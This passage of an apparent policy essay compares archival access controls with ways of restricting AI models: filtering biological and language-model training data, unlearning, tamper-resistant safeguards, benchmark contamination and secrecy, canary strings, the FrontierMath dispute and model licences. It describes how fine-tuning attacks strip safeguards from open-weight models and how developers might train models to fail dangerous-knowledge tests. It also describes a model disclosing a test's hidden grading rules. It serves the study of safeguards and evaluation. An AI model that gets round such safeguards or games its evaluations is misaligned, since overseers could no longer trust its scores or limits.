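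Guaranteed deadlines and appeals would limit ordinary delays, but even a few weeks would have been too long that January. It might be better to reverse the default for newly discovered human viruses and keep data open unless the panel closes them. The drawback is that if the panel later restricted the data, nobody could take back what laboratories had already published. That risk is probably worth taking for a virus that is already spreading, because vaccine designers need the data at once.

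### What ESM3 and Evo 2 lost

The levels assume that a model trained without certain data will be worse at related tasks. Two biological models provide evidence, because their developers left viral data out of the training set before publishing the weights. ESM3, from the company EvolutionaryScale, is a protein model. Evo 2, from the Arc Institute and its partners, is the DNA model that Mao and colleagues tested for memorisation.

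To prepare the open version of ESM3, Hayes, Rao and colleagues (2025, supplement) removed 10.6 million sequences that resembled viral proteins or proteins from organisms on an American list of dangerous agents and toxins. They also deleted 14 per cent of the keywords that users could put in a prompt, because they were associated with viruses or toxins. For comparison, they trained a model of the same size on unfiltered data, using the same amount of computing.

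Both models predicted how mutations would affect proteins, and the researchers compared the predictions with laboratory measurements. A correlation of 1 would be perfect, and 0 would mean no relationship. On viral proteins, filtering reduced the average correlation from 0.28 to 0.17, about the level of a simple method that has no information about the protein family. On other proteins, the average fell only from 0.46 to 0.45.

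This is close to what an archivist wants from redacting a page, but the filter did not affect all of the model's virus-related abilities equally. The score for predicting the shapes of viral proteins fell only from 0.60 to 0.56. An older method also predicted the effects of viral mutations better than the unfiltered model did, so removing this ability may have reduced the marginal risk very little.

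Brixi, Durrant and colleagues trained Evo 2 on data that excluded viruses that infect organisms with complex cells, including humans (*Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*). The model's predictions for proteins from human viruses did not correlate with measured fitness, and when testers tried to make it generate such proteins, the results were effectively random. They published the weights, code and training data, but warned that further training for a specific task might get around the protection. Wei, Siegel and Henderson report in *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* that the filtered model had kept some ability to model viruses and could quickly regain more, although its predictions remained too modest and unreliable for easy misuse.

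The New York Times (2026) reported in August that scientists at the Arc Institute had become the first to use AI to create new kinds of viruses. The work raised hopes for new medicines and fears of new pathogens, and excluding all viral data would make both the medicines and the pathogens less likely. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) warns that exclusion can remove large amounts of data, while the most competitive models use all the data available.

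Other developers can also fill the gap with their own models. *Predicting the evolutionary and functional landscapes of viruses* introduces LucaVirus, a model built for virology, where technical and biosafety problems had limited the use of ESM and Evo. *Protein Set Transformer* describes another viral model and judges its risk to be low, partly because only 0.2 per cent of the viruses in its training data infect humans. Each developer currently makes this judgement for itself, but researchers who proposed the data levels want clear rules that apply to everyone, according to Euronews (2026).

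### Filtering a language model's corpus

General-purpose language models learn about viruses from ordinary text, along with everything else. Developers usually deal with this late in development, by training the model to refuse dangerous requests. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes the argument that such training often only puts a "wrapper" around abilities the model still has. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that a motivated user can remove the wrapper from an open-weight model. Developers might do better to keep the dangerous material out of the training corpus.

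In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training several language models from scratch, some on filtered data and some on unfiltered data. Each model had 6.9 billion weights, which is small by current standards, and learned from 550 billion tokens. The filter searched every document for terms linked to dangerous biology. More than 90 per cent of documents contained too few of these terms to be flagged. The strict version of the filter discarded every flagged document. A milder version, used in the last phase of training, passed flagged documents to a small classifier and kept those it rated as harmless, which reduced the share discarded in that phase from about 9 to 5 per cent. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing needed for training.

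The researchers tested what the models had missed with questions about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. The standard multiple-choice test was too easy to game, since always choosing the longest answer scored 46 per cent. They dropped questions that other models could guess from the options alone, and ran another version that did not show the options together. The filtered models did no better than chance on that harder version, and their unrelated abilities showed no decline.

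O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the filtered models further on relevant text. The models resisted for up to 10,000 steps (a step is one adjustment of the weights) and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as the post-training safeguards tested for comparison. The test was also longer than any in the similar studies they reviewed. But 300 million tokens is less than a thousandth of the text the models originally learned from, so an attacker with more data and patience might get further.

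The filtered models could still use information that a user supplied. They did well on questions that came with a scientific abstract containing the answer, so a search tool could make up for some of the knowledge they lacked. A second safeguard, added after training, stopped them from using supplied text in this way, but no combination of safeguards withstood an attack that used both further training and supplied text.

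O'Brien and colleagues point out that this weakness could be useful in a hosted model. A developer could keep sensitive facts in a separate database and connect it to the model only for trusted users. The developer could then restrict access as an archive does, because a database consists of separate records that can be closed individually.

Discarding whole documents also loses harmless passages. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens, which is closer to blacking out a line than to closing a file. They used medical knowledge as a safe substitute for dangerous knowledge. Token filtering weakened the models' medical knowledge as much as document filtering did, with less damage to other abilities. In their largest models it caused a 7,000-fold "compute slowdown": an unfiltered model could reach the same level on medical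 text with about one seven-thousandth of the computing.

Filtering had a stronger effect on larger models, across a hundredfold range of sizes. This is encouraging because larger models might have been better at filling the gaps. Rathi and Radford could also train the filtered models to respond appropriately to questions about medicine. That matters for safety, because a model that knows little about a subject might fail to recognise the questions it should refuse.

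Several leading developers had mentioned filtering their training data by August 2025, but O'Brien and colleagues found that none had given precise details of what they removed, how much, or how they checked the result. Archives, by contrast, often list a file in their catalogue even when nobody may read it. *The time window before biological AI spreads*, a commentary on Evo 2, notes that inaccessible datasets leave outsiders uncertain about what a model can do. Publishing a description of each filter would reduce that uncertainty without releasing the removed material.

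### Unlearning after training

A developer that discovers a dangerous ability in a finished model can try unlearning, which is cheaper than a new training run. Unlearning adjusts the weights so that the model does badly on a chosen subject and, ideally, as well as before on everything else.

Most current unlearning methods seem to hide knowledge rather than remove it. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, describes an evaluation in which unlearning was hardly more robust than ordinary safety training. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) compares a new method with older ones and finds that none withstood deliberate further training, which soon restored nearly all the lost performance. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that the most tamper-resistant unlearning methods withstand at most several hundred steps of further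 training, far fewer than the 10,000 that filtered models resisted.

Newer methods do somewhat better. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) compares models that had lost almost the same amount of knowledge, so that no method could look robust just because it had removed more or less at the start. Less of the knowledge came back with the new technique, but some still did.

Unlearning can also harm innocent uses. The survey describes models that give worse answers to harmless questions because the questions contain words from the removed subject. For example, a veterinary student who asks about a vaccine might get a poor answer.

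Unlearning is more promising when the developer keeps the weights, because the developer can't repeat the removal once a copy is on someone else's computer. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* suggests that if customers fine-tune a hosted model and some of the removed knowledge returns, the developer can remove it again with little compute before the customers use the model.

### Safeguards built to survive fine-tuning

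Some researchers leave the knowledge in place and try to make the safeguards around it harder to remove. One method, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), simulates attempts to undo a model's safety training and adjusts the weights until the safeguards survive them. Another, SEAM, is meant to make harmful fine-tuning backfire. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) tested both and found that simple attacks could defeat them.

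Safeguards can also disappear when nobody is attacking them. O'Brien and colleagues tested circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal processing of dangerous material. It quickly lost its effect when they trained the model further on harmless text, whereas filtered models did not regain the missing knowledge. A company that adapts an open-weight model to its own documents might therefore remove a safeguard without knowing it, and then pass on the altered model.

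The best safeguards are hard to identify because researchers have tended to test their own methods against different attacks. *TamperBench* (2026) offers a common set of tests and applies nine kinds of tampering to 21 open-weight models. Companies rarely publish such results before releasing a model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) identifies only one frontier open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported trying to retrain it for harmful purposes as a test.

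According to the same work, a model might resist thousands of training steps and still be quick and cheap to alter, so the number of steps is useful for comparing safeguards but does not show how much time or money an attacker would need. Özcan and colleagues favour more investment in safeguards of this kind, but describe them as early-stage and technically demanding.

### Why a model may not stay redacted

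A reader cannot recover blacked-out words from the page alone, but may work them out from other records. Model weights are different because someone who holds them can train the model further on material that was left out of its training data. The model may also have inferred some of that material from the rest of the data.

Retraining is possible only if someone can get the missing data. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore argue that controlling functional data would make it safer to publish biological models. But their scheme doesn't cover existing data, and the viral genomes that Evo 2's developers excluded came from a field with large public databases. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* concludes that filtering slows or deters attackers but does not block them completely. It also discusses how language models could help people remove safeguards from biological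 models, which would shorten the delay. Filtering will probably stay effective longest where the missing data are new, expensive to produce and held in a secure environment.

The evidence on inference comes mainly from artificial tasks. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which researchers fine-tuned models on scattered clues about a concept. No single clue identified the concept, but the models inferred it and used it in new tasks. An archivist can check a few related files for revealing combinations, but a developer would have to check billions of documents and might not recognise a combination that a model could use.

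That experiment didn't test whether a model could reconstruct a filtered branch of science, which would be much harder. O'Brien's filtered models were trained on plenty of ordinary biology and still failed questions on the excluded parts. The risk that a model will infer what was filtered out is a reason to test it before release, but so far it is a weaker objection to filtering than the risk of retraining.

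These results complicate Shevlane's claim that there is "no sweet spot" in publishing part of a technology. Users of the chatbot DialoGPT only had to replace one missing piece of code. A filtered language model works well from the start but lacks a whole body of knowledge, which takes much more effort to replace. There may be a sweet spot for subjects that depend heavily on specialised facts. One seems less likely for cyberattacks, because attackers need much of the same knowledge about software that programmers need to repair it.

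### A smaller or filtered model as a substitute

A developer can publish a lesser version of a model and keep the full one on its own servers, just as a survey archive offers less detailed versions of a file.

The open version of ESM3, for example, is filtered and has 1.4 billion weights, while the largest version has 98 billion and was not published. The open version scored 0.80 for predicting the shapes of one set of test proteins and the largest scored 0.88, which means many biologists would lose fairly little by using the smaller one. Users must log in and accept terms for non-commercial use before they receive the weights, according to EvolutionaryScale's *Model Card for esm3-sm-open-v1*. Like survey archives, EvolutionaryScale tried to make the file safer before offering it for download under a license.

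Making a model smaller is a cruder measure than filtering it, because it tends to weaken useful and dangerous abilities together. It may, however, limit what the model can infer from its training data. In *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025), GPT-4o used facts from earlier training to work out which fictitious chatbot had produced certain examples, while the smaller GPT-4o mini showed no sign of doing so. But both models are old, and current small models may well be able to do this. A developer that treats a certain size as safe would have to keep lowering the limit as small models improve.

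Releasing a small model's weights can also make a larger, closed version easier to attack. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that attackers may use open-weight models to find weaknesses in similar closed ones, since nobody monitors what they do with their own copy. A developer should therefore test whether attacks that work on the small model also work on the large one before publishing the small model's weights.

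Filtering also takes the missing part away from the people with the best reasons to use it. A model without viral data is of little help to someone designing a flu vaccine. An archive would send that researcher to its secure environment. Similarly, a developer could offer the full model as a hosted service, perhaps with the user checks that *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) describes for biological tools. The developer would then normally have to train and maintain two models, or more if it wanted to restrict several subjects separately.

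*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) proposes a way to produce all the versions in one training run. Its method, GRAM, adds a separate module for each sensitive subject and directs what the model learns about that subject into the module. The developer can then switch modules on or off for different users. For example, it could give a virologist the virology module but not the cybersecurity module, and publish the base model with neither. The researchers tested models with up to 5 billion weights and found that switching on several modules together did not reduce performance.

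This is the closest equivalent to closing one folder in a box, but knowledge is harder to separate than paper files. A lesson on how cells make proteins helps to explain both ordinary biology and viruses, so the developer has to decide where it belongs. Separation can also waste computing power. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) tried to confine biology to part of a model trained on Wikipedia. A model trained with an earlier version of the technique finished training at the level a mildly filtered model had reached a fifth of the way through. The new version offered a better balance between removing biology and keeping other knowledge.

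If such methods work on much larger models, they would make it cheaper to offer different tiers of the same model. But anyone who downloaded the base model could still try to train it on the missing subject. A developer should therefore publish the base model only if it could accept the risk of someone succeeding, and should keep the modules on its own servers.

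## How can evaluation data be shared without spoiling it?

Developers can tell whether filtering or unlearning has worked only by testing the model, so they have to protect the test as well. Test makers restrict access mostly for this reason. Archives rarely face this problem, because reading a record does not spoil it for the next reader. Their restrictions mostly protect the owners of the records or the people described in them.

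Contamination, the presence of test questions or their answers in the training data, makes a score partly a measure of memory.

### How far contamination raises scores

The clearest evidence comes from contaminating models on purpose. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained small language models from scratch on web text mixed with between 0 and 3,162 copies of MATH, a test of 5,000 competition problems. Ten copies or fewer hardly changed the scores, but about 100 copies raised them sharply. The gain disappeared when the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, so the models had memorised solutions without learning the mathematics.

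The same experiment suggests that testers can detect memorisation by making a model pick its words more randomly and seeing how far its score falls. Raising the randomness setting from zero to one cut the scores of heavily contaminated models by a factor of up to 40, but those of clean or lightly contaminated models by a factor of only about two. However, the largest model had 344 million weights, and a bigger one might reproduce a memorised solution more reliably even at the higher setting.

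A few copies of a test, added late in training, are enough to inflate a model's score on it. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) describes a model fine-tuned on 10,000 ordinary examples plus three copies of six tests. It averaged 53 per cent on those tests, compared with 42 per cent for a version trained on 15,000 ordinary examples alone and 61 per cent for one trained on 1.2 million. The copied tests therefore produced more than half the gain that came from using eighty times as much ordinary data.

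Filters can find exact copies of test questions in training data fairly easily, but they miss questions that pose the same problem in different words. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the training data of Olmo 3, a model whose developers publish that data. They found rewordings of every problem in the programming test MBPP and of 76 per cent of those in CodeForces, another programming test. No standard filter removed more than 6.5 per cent of the rewordings.

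They then fine-tuned models on rewordings of half the questions in MuSR, a test of reasoning about stories. At roughly the rate of duplication they had found in the real corpus, scores on the other half rose by 10 to 11 percentage points. This is a problem for anyone who publishes half a test and keeps the other half secret, because training on the public half can raise scores on both. Schaeffer's models gained nothing on reworded problems, but they were at most a twentieth of the size, and the test was mixed into general web text rather than used in a separate round of training.

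Contamination can also fade. In *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), researchers planted test questions during a model's training and found that much of the benefit wore off as training continued, although it lasted for questions repeated 144 times. Many developers increase the exposure by keeping only the web pages that an automatic classifier rates as high quality, because test questions tend to rate well. *Gaperon* (2025) estimates that keeping the top 5 per cent of pages, as rated by one such classifier, makes a leaked question about 20 times as likely to appear in a training batch.

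Researchers have found that some released models reproduce test questions. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) examined four base models, which have had their main training but have not been tuned to follow instructions. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out the next questions in the test, in order and with the answers, once including a typing error from the original. It reproduced 96 per cent of HumanEval, a programming test, and 80 per cent of GSM8K, a test of school arithmetic.

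When the researchers marked every recited question wrong, ERNIE's average over 20 tests fell from 85 to 69, moving it from first to last among the four models. DeepSeek's model lost only 1.5 points. This correction probably lowers ERNIE's score too much, since a model may also be able to solve a question it has memorised. The correction also misses any question a model learned in a reworded form.

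Grading rules can leak as well. Terminal-Bench gives AI agents computer tasks and checks the results with hidden tests. One task asks for a harmony in the style of Bach. When researchers asked Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, to list its instructions for this task, it included the four vocal ranges that the hidden test checks, which the instructions never mention. This case alone is weak evidence, because a musician might guess the usual ranges. But K3.1 Pro mentioned apparent hidden rules while solving 9 of 63 tasks, compared with only one for its predecessor.

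Contamination seems to matter most for difficult questions. *BenchChecker* (2026) removed the contaminated bugs from two tests of bug fixing and recalculated the top ten results. Overall results fell by up to 12 per cent on SWE-bench Verified and by up to 56 per cent on Multi-SWE-bench. On SWE-bench Verified, results fell by more than 20 per cent for bugs rated at one to four hours of work, but by less than 10 per cent for quicker ones.

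### From public questions to private sets

Many test makers publish everything, as with HumanEval and GSM8K. Anyone can then run the test, check the answers and train on them.

A gated download resembles an archive's licensed download. To download GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, users log in and promise not to post the questions online in plain text. ERNIE still reproduced 35 per cent of GPQA's main set, while the other three models reproduced none of it. Baidu may have trained ERNIE on a copy obtained through the gate or on one that somebody else had posted, and the terms give GPQA's makers no way to find out which.

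Other test makers publish some questions and keep the rest private. Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge across many subjects, has 2,500 public questions. According to Scale Labs, the research arm of one of the test's makers, the makers also keep a private set and occasionally use it to measure overfitting to the public questions. If a model does much better on the public questions than on private ones of the same difficulty, it has probably trained on the public ones.

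ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle tests, has a stricter system. The latest version puts a model in a small grid world without instructions, where it has to work out the rules and the goal by acting. ARC Prize, the non-profit foundation behind the series, has two private sets of questions. It tests commercial models on a "semi-private" set, which means the questions have to pass through the companies' servers. It decides its prize competition using a fully private set that only a few trusted parties can see.

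The foundation requires the companies to agree to keep no data from the tests. It has to trust them to comply, much as the UK Data Service trusts users to destroy their copies, and it admits that some questions may leak over time. It therefore releases a new version of the test roughly once a year. It also compares scores on the public and semi-private sets. If the gap between the scores narrows, the semi-private questions may have leaked, or developers may have tuned their models to that kind of puzzle.

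For some open-source systems, entrants send their code to the foundation instead of receiving the tasks. Its staff swap in the semi-private tasks and run the code, much as OpenSAFELY runs researchers' code on medical records. This is harder with a commercial model, because the company doesn't want to hand over the weights. A secure enclave like the one Google DeepMind tried would let the company keep its weights private and the foundation keep its tasks private.

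The last of the three cases, FrontierMath, is a set of very hard mathematics problems in four tiers of difficulty. The research group Epoch AI produced it, and OpenAI paid for it. The FrontierMath figures in the table predate a revision in June 2026.

| Test | Published | Kept back | Outsiders with access to what is kept back |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 | 25 environments | 55 semi-private, 55 private | Companies' servers receive the semi-private ones during tests; a few trusted parties can see the private ones |
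| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 questions | A further private set | Companies' servers, when the makers test hosted models |
| FrontierMath | 12 problems | 290 in Tiers 1–3, 48 in Tier 4 | OpenAI has all 290 problems and 237 of their solutions, and 28 Tier 4 problems with solutions |

The ARC-AGI-3 counts come from Stanford AIMS Lab's *ARC-AGI-3*, which also says the foundation does not consider public scores a valid measure of progress. The previous version had 120 tasks in each private set. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes even its fully private set as only "theoretically free from leakage".

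### The dispute over FrontierMath

Epoch AI announced FrontierMath in November 2024. The mathematicians who wrote the problems had signed confidentiality agreements and been told not to discuss them by email. On 20 December OpenAI announced its o3 model, claiming that it scored about 25 per cent on the benchmark, and a new version of the FrontierMath paper thanked the company for its support. *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, then complained that many contributors had not known who was paying.

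Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* sets out the terms. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It also had the solutions, except those for a set of 50 problems that Epoch AI was still preparing. OpenAI would receive that set without solutions. Epoch AI could publish results for any company's models but needed OpenAI's written permission to show anyone else the questions. An Epoch AI staff member apologised on the forum for not telling contributors about the arrangement, and said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the material.

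One contributor replied that even a written promise would be hard to check, and that developers often do not notice what they are training on. Others pointed out that OpenAI could benefit without training on the problems. It could run the test on many small experimental models and keep whichever changes raised the score, which its competitors could not do. In archival terms, OpenAI was the depositor, which would normally entitle it to set conditions, but its own models were also being tested.

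Scores on the held-out problems provide some evidence of whether sharing the others spoiled them. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52 per cent of the Tier 1–3 problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42 per cent of the held-out ones. But in Tier 4 it solved 25 per cent of the shared problems and 55 per cent of the held-out ones. Neither difference was statistically significant. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that an earlier model, GPT-5 Pro, solved eight Tier 4 problems over two runs, five of which were held out.

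These results make large-scale cheating unlikely, but the held-out sets are too small to rule out a modest advantage. With only 53 held-out solutions in Tiers 1–3, the gap would have to reach about 15 percentage points to be statistically significant. Test makers who want a held-out set to serve as a check on a sponsor should make it much larger and finish it before the sponsor announces any scores.

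### Canary strings

A canary string is a unique run of characters that a test maker puts in every file of a test so that developers can search for it and leave those files out of training. The DNA canaries described earlier were planted to measure memorisation instead. BIG-bench, a large collection of language tests, popularised the idea in 2022. Other test makers often included BIG-bench's string within their own, so that a developer who filtered for BIG-bench's string would catch their tests too.

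Like a Traditional Knowledge Label, a canary string works only if other people respect it. A developer who wants to train on a test can ignore the string or delete it, as *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (2025) points out. The string also doesn't help if somebody copies the questions to another website without it, or rewrites them.

If a model can reproduce the string, its developer failed to filter out at least one document that contained it. Another LessWrong post, *reasons to care about canary strings*, lists models that have reproduced it, including GPT-4, Gemini 3 Pro and several Claude models up to Opus 4.5. This does not prove that those models trained on the test questions, because people also put the string in blog posts and discussions about tests.

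Google chose to search for the text of test questions rather than filter by canary string. The post argues that this is weaker, but a commenter with direct knowledge of Gemini replies that it is stronger because it also catches copies without the string. Developers could easily do both. Searching for the string takes almost no effort, and it can catch tests that a text search would miss because the developer doesn't have the questions.

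### Questions that are dangerous to publish

Some tests would need restrictions even if no model ever trained on them. A test of whether a model could help someone make a pathogen more dangerous needs hard questions and correct answers, and a good collection of these could help a person trying to do that. Even without the answers, a reader might learn from the questions which steps experts consider difficult.

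One solution is to publish questions on safer, related topics. The WMDP benchmark, which Li, Pan and colleagues introduced in 2024, has more than 3,600 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. They cover knowledge close to what an attacker would need, and the makers removed sensitive material before publishing them. O'Brien and colleagues used the biology questions to test their filtered models. The drawback is that a model might do well on related topics and still be unable to help with an attack, or do poorly on them and still be able to help.

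The Virology Capabilities Test (2025) was designed to be closer to real laboratory work. Its 322 questions, about solving practical problems in experiments with viruses, are shared selectively instead of being published. An enclave, like the one in the British institute's trial with Anthropic, can also protect such questions.

Cybersecurity tests are more often public. Cybench (2024) consists of 40 tasks from hacking competitions, in which entrants break into practice systems. Entrants often publish their solutions afterwards, so releasing the tasks again adds little risk. However, those solutions may be in a model's training data, which would contaminate the test.

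Publishing a test of dangerous knowledge can also make scores misleadingly low. Developers want a low score on such a test, so a careless or dishonest developer could train a model to fail those particular questions while leaving most of the knowledge in place. Private questions on the same subject would help to reveal this.

The two reasons for secrecy also stop applying at different times. Once models can easily pass a test, contamination matters little and the test's makers can publish it. A question about a dangerous pathogen may be just as dangerous after every model can answer it. A test maker should therefore record which reason applies to each question, as an archive records whether it closed a file for privacy or for copyright.

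### Checking a test that nobody can see

Outsiders cannot check the answers to a test they cannot see. In 2024 Epoch AI re-examined a random sample of FrontierMath problems and estimated that about 1 in 20 had errors. In May 2026 it announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third. People had been comparing models partly on faulty questions until the corrected version, described in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, addressed errors in 42 per cent of the problems.

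Secrecy was probably not the only cause of the errors. The problems are hard even for specialists, public tests contain errors too, and Epoch AI's own staff ran the review that found these ones. But more readers would have had more chances to notice the mistakes.

Publishing a sample of a test's problems helps outsiders judge its quality. If 42 per cent of the problems were faulty, 12 chosen at random would include about five faulty ones, and the chance of including none would be about 1 in 700. Mathematicians who checked such a sample carefully would have seen that something was badly wrong. The sample has to be random, because a test maker that publishes only its best problems will make the whole test look better than it is.

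A sample is less useful for interpreting scores. *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* argues that a reader who cannot see the problems cannot interpret a jump from 30 to 60 per cent. The model might have become much better at mathematics, or it might have solved a batch of unexpectedly easy problems. Publishing an expert's difficulty rating for each problem, along with which models solved it, would partly answer this objection without revealing the problem.

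An outside audit can go further if the auditors see enough. ARC Prize has a panel of three academics who review its scoring, security and publication rules, but they do not check every result. For FrontierMath, the most useful auditors would have been mathematicians with access to a large random share of the problems and no connection to an AI company. They would have needed to sign the same confidentiality agreements as the authors.

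Releasing a test after it is no longer in use allows the fullest check, but by then people have already relied on the scores. Releasing it is still worthwhile because others can correct the published results and learn which kinds of question failed.

Epoch AI has also tried publishing mathematical problems that nobody has solved, so there are no answers to hide. It sells access to programs that check proposed solutions. On its *FrontierMath* page about these open problems, Epoch AI commits to giving access uniformly and to no one exclusively, which avoids the main complaint about the earlier arrangement. But each problem works as a test only until someone solves it, and the method suits only subjects in which a program can check whether an answer is right.

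### GSM1k, from private test to public deposit

By 2024 researchers suspected that models had memorised GSM8K, a public arithmetic test. To find out, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, commissioned GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems of the same kind. They wanted the two tests to be equally difficult, so that any difference in scores would point to contamination. As one check, they showed people four old problems and one new one. People picked out the new one 22 per cent of the time, compared with the 20 per cent expected from guessing.

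While the test was in use, its makers published only 50 problems, enough to show the style. They still had to send the others to hosted models, and Scale Labs acknowledged that this relied on developers being "mindful" not to train on variations of them. Some models did up to 8 per cent worse on the new problems than on the old, while many of the leading ones did about equally well on both.

The makers had also said in advance when they would publish the test. One trigger was leading open models scoring 95 per cent. Deciding early was sensible, because a company can always find a reason to keep a useful test private for another year. By about March 2025, the data were public in Scale AI's *gsm1k* repository, with a question and a numerical answer for each problem.

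An archivist would have asked for more documentation. The description, citation and licence fields are blank in the information file that came with the data. Users would also want to know which 50 problems were public from the start, which companies received the rest during testing, and whether anyone had corrected an answer. The makers could easily have supplied this, since they ran the tests themselves.

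After the deposit, a high score on GSM1k is weak evidence about any new model, because its developer may have collected the file with other web data. The test still works on older models if their weights are available. DeepSeek finished R1 before the deposit, so anyone who downloaded the model in January 2025 can still run it on the problems and get an unaffected score.

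## What can a licence enforce once weights have been downloaded?

DeepSeek gave up nearly all control over R1 by publishing its weights under the MIT licence, a software licence that allows almost any use. Many other developers want to release weights but still limit what people do with them. They rely on licensed downloads, as the UK Data Service does, but the service offers only files that it has already made fairly harmless, and it knows who downloads them.

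### Does anyone own the weights?

A licence is strongest when it rests on copyright. Copyright law forbids copying a novel, whether or not the reader has agreed to anything, and a licence permits some copying under certain conditions. Anyone who breaks the conditions loses that permission, and the owner can sue even a stranger who got the file third-hand.

Copyright in the weights themselves is doubtful. American law protects only what a human author created, and it excludes procedures, systems and methods of operation. Nobody chose the billions of numbers that make up the weights, although a developer could argue that its staff chose the training data and settings, much as a photographer chooses the light and the angle. Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, suggest that a court could regard the numbers as purely functional. *Current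 Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) finds no settled precedent but considers copyright unlikely. The Turing Way, an open handbook for data scientists, calls the question open and reports that many organisations take the calculated risk of treating weights as copyrightable.

A developer can also rely on contract law, which applies even if copyright does not protect the weights, but a contract binds only the people who accept it. If one user accepts the terms, downloads the weights and posts them on a public site, a second user who downloads them there has not agreed to anything. The developer could sue the first user, if it could identify them. Even that claim might fail, because some American courts will not enforce a contract term that forbids copying something copyright does not protect.

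The UK Data Service's licence is also a contract, so it would not bind a stranger who found a survey file on a lost memory stick. But statutes would still restrict much of what the stranger could do with the file. British law makes it an offence to re-identify people in de-identified personal data without permission, and misusing controlled ONS data can lead to a fine or prison. Someone who finds a set of model weights has no comparable duty.

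By the end of 2024, Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had sought damages or a court order to enforce its terms, although there were good test cases. For example, the usual licence for Stable Diffusion forbids harassment, and many people had used the model to make sexual images of real people without their consent. The San Francisco City Attorney, not the developers, used California's law on unfair business practices to sue the owners of websites that made such images.

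Henderson and Lemley conclude that legislators should forbid harmful uses directly. For harmful images, a statute is clearly better than a licence, because it binds everyone and the harm is the same whichever model made the images. A licence may still influence companies with legal departments, which tend to avoid uncertain terms even when nobody has sued over them.

### RAIL, Llama and the gated download

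Responsible AI Licenses (RAIL) are the most common model licences that restrict particular uses. The standard version for models has thirteen restrictions, including bans on exploiting minors, impersonating people without their consent and providing medical advice. Some are broad enough to bar useful work, so a clinic that wanted a model to explain test results would have to ask for an exception. Anyone may otherwise use, alter and share the model free of charge, as long as they attach at least the same restrictions to any copy or altered version they pass on.

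Meta's Llama licences combine rules on harmful use with commercial ones. Companies that had more than 700 million monthly users when a model came out need a separate licence. The Llama 2 licence barred users from using the model's output to improve other language models. The Llama 3.1 licence dropped that ban and instead required the name of any derived model to begin with "Llama".

A developer can combine either licence with a gated download on Hugging Face, which requires users to log in, share their username and email address with the developer, and accept the terms before they can download the file. The developer can approve requests automatically or one by one. Registration at the UK Data Service is similar, but it usually provides much stronger proof of identity than an email address, because most users log in through their university, which knows who they are.

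| | UK Data Service licence | RAIL | Llama 3.1 licence | Hugging Face gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may have a copy | Registered users | Anyone | Almost anyone | Account holders whom the developer approves |
| Main limits on use | No identifying people; no commercial use without permission | Thirteen kinds of restricted use | A list of harmful uses; a separate licence for the largest companies | Those in the attached licence |
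| Passing on copies | Only to other registered users | Allowed, with the same restrictions | Allowed, with the licence attached | Depends on the attached licence |
| When access ends | When the project ends; users destroy all copies | No fixed date | No fixed date; users must delete the model if Meta ends the agreement over a breach | The developer can block new downloads only |

Users of the UK Data Service may not share safeguarded files with anyone who isn't registered, so its register lists everyone who may lawfully hold a copy. RAIL and Llama licences have no such rule. Someone Meta has approved may post an identical copy of the weights where no approval is needed, provided the licence goes with it. The developer's list of approved users then covers only downloads made directly from the developer.

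Some licence terms are impossible to carry out. Stable Diffusion's original RAIL licence reserved the right to restrict misuse "remotely or otherwise", but a developer has no connection to a file on somebody's hard disk. Other terms contradict each other. Some developers publish a model under the permissive Apache software licence and add a list of forbidden uses. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* argues that the two are incompatible, because Apache grants broad rights without conditions on use and its list of conditions for redistribution is complete.

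### How often the terms get lost

RAIL licences spread quickly at first. According to *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses* (2024), their share of licensed models on Hugging Face rose from 1 per cent in September 2022 to 24 per cent in January 2024. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (2025) found a share of only 12.1 per cent the following year. The number of RAIL models had nearly doubled, to about 78,000, but the number of models under other licences had grown faster. *The AI Community Building the Future?* (2024) found that 65 per cent of models had no licence at all.

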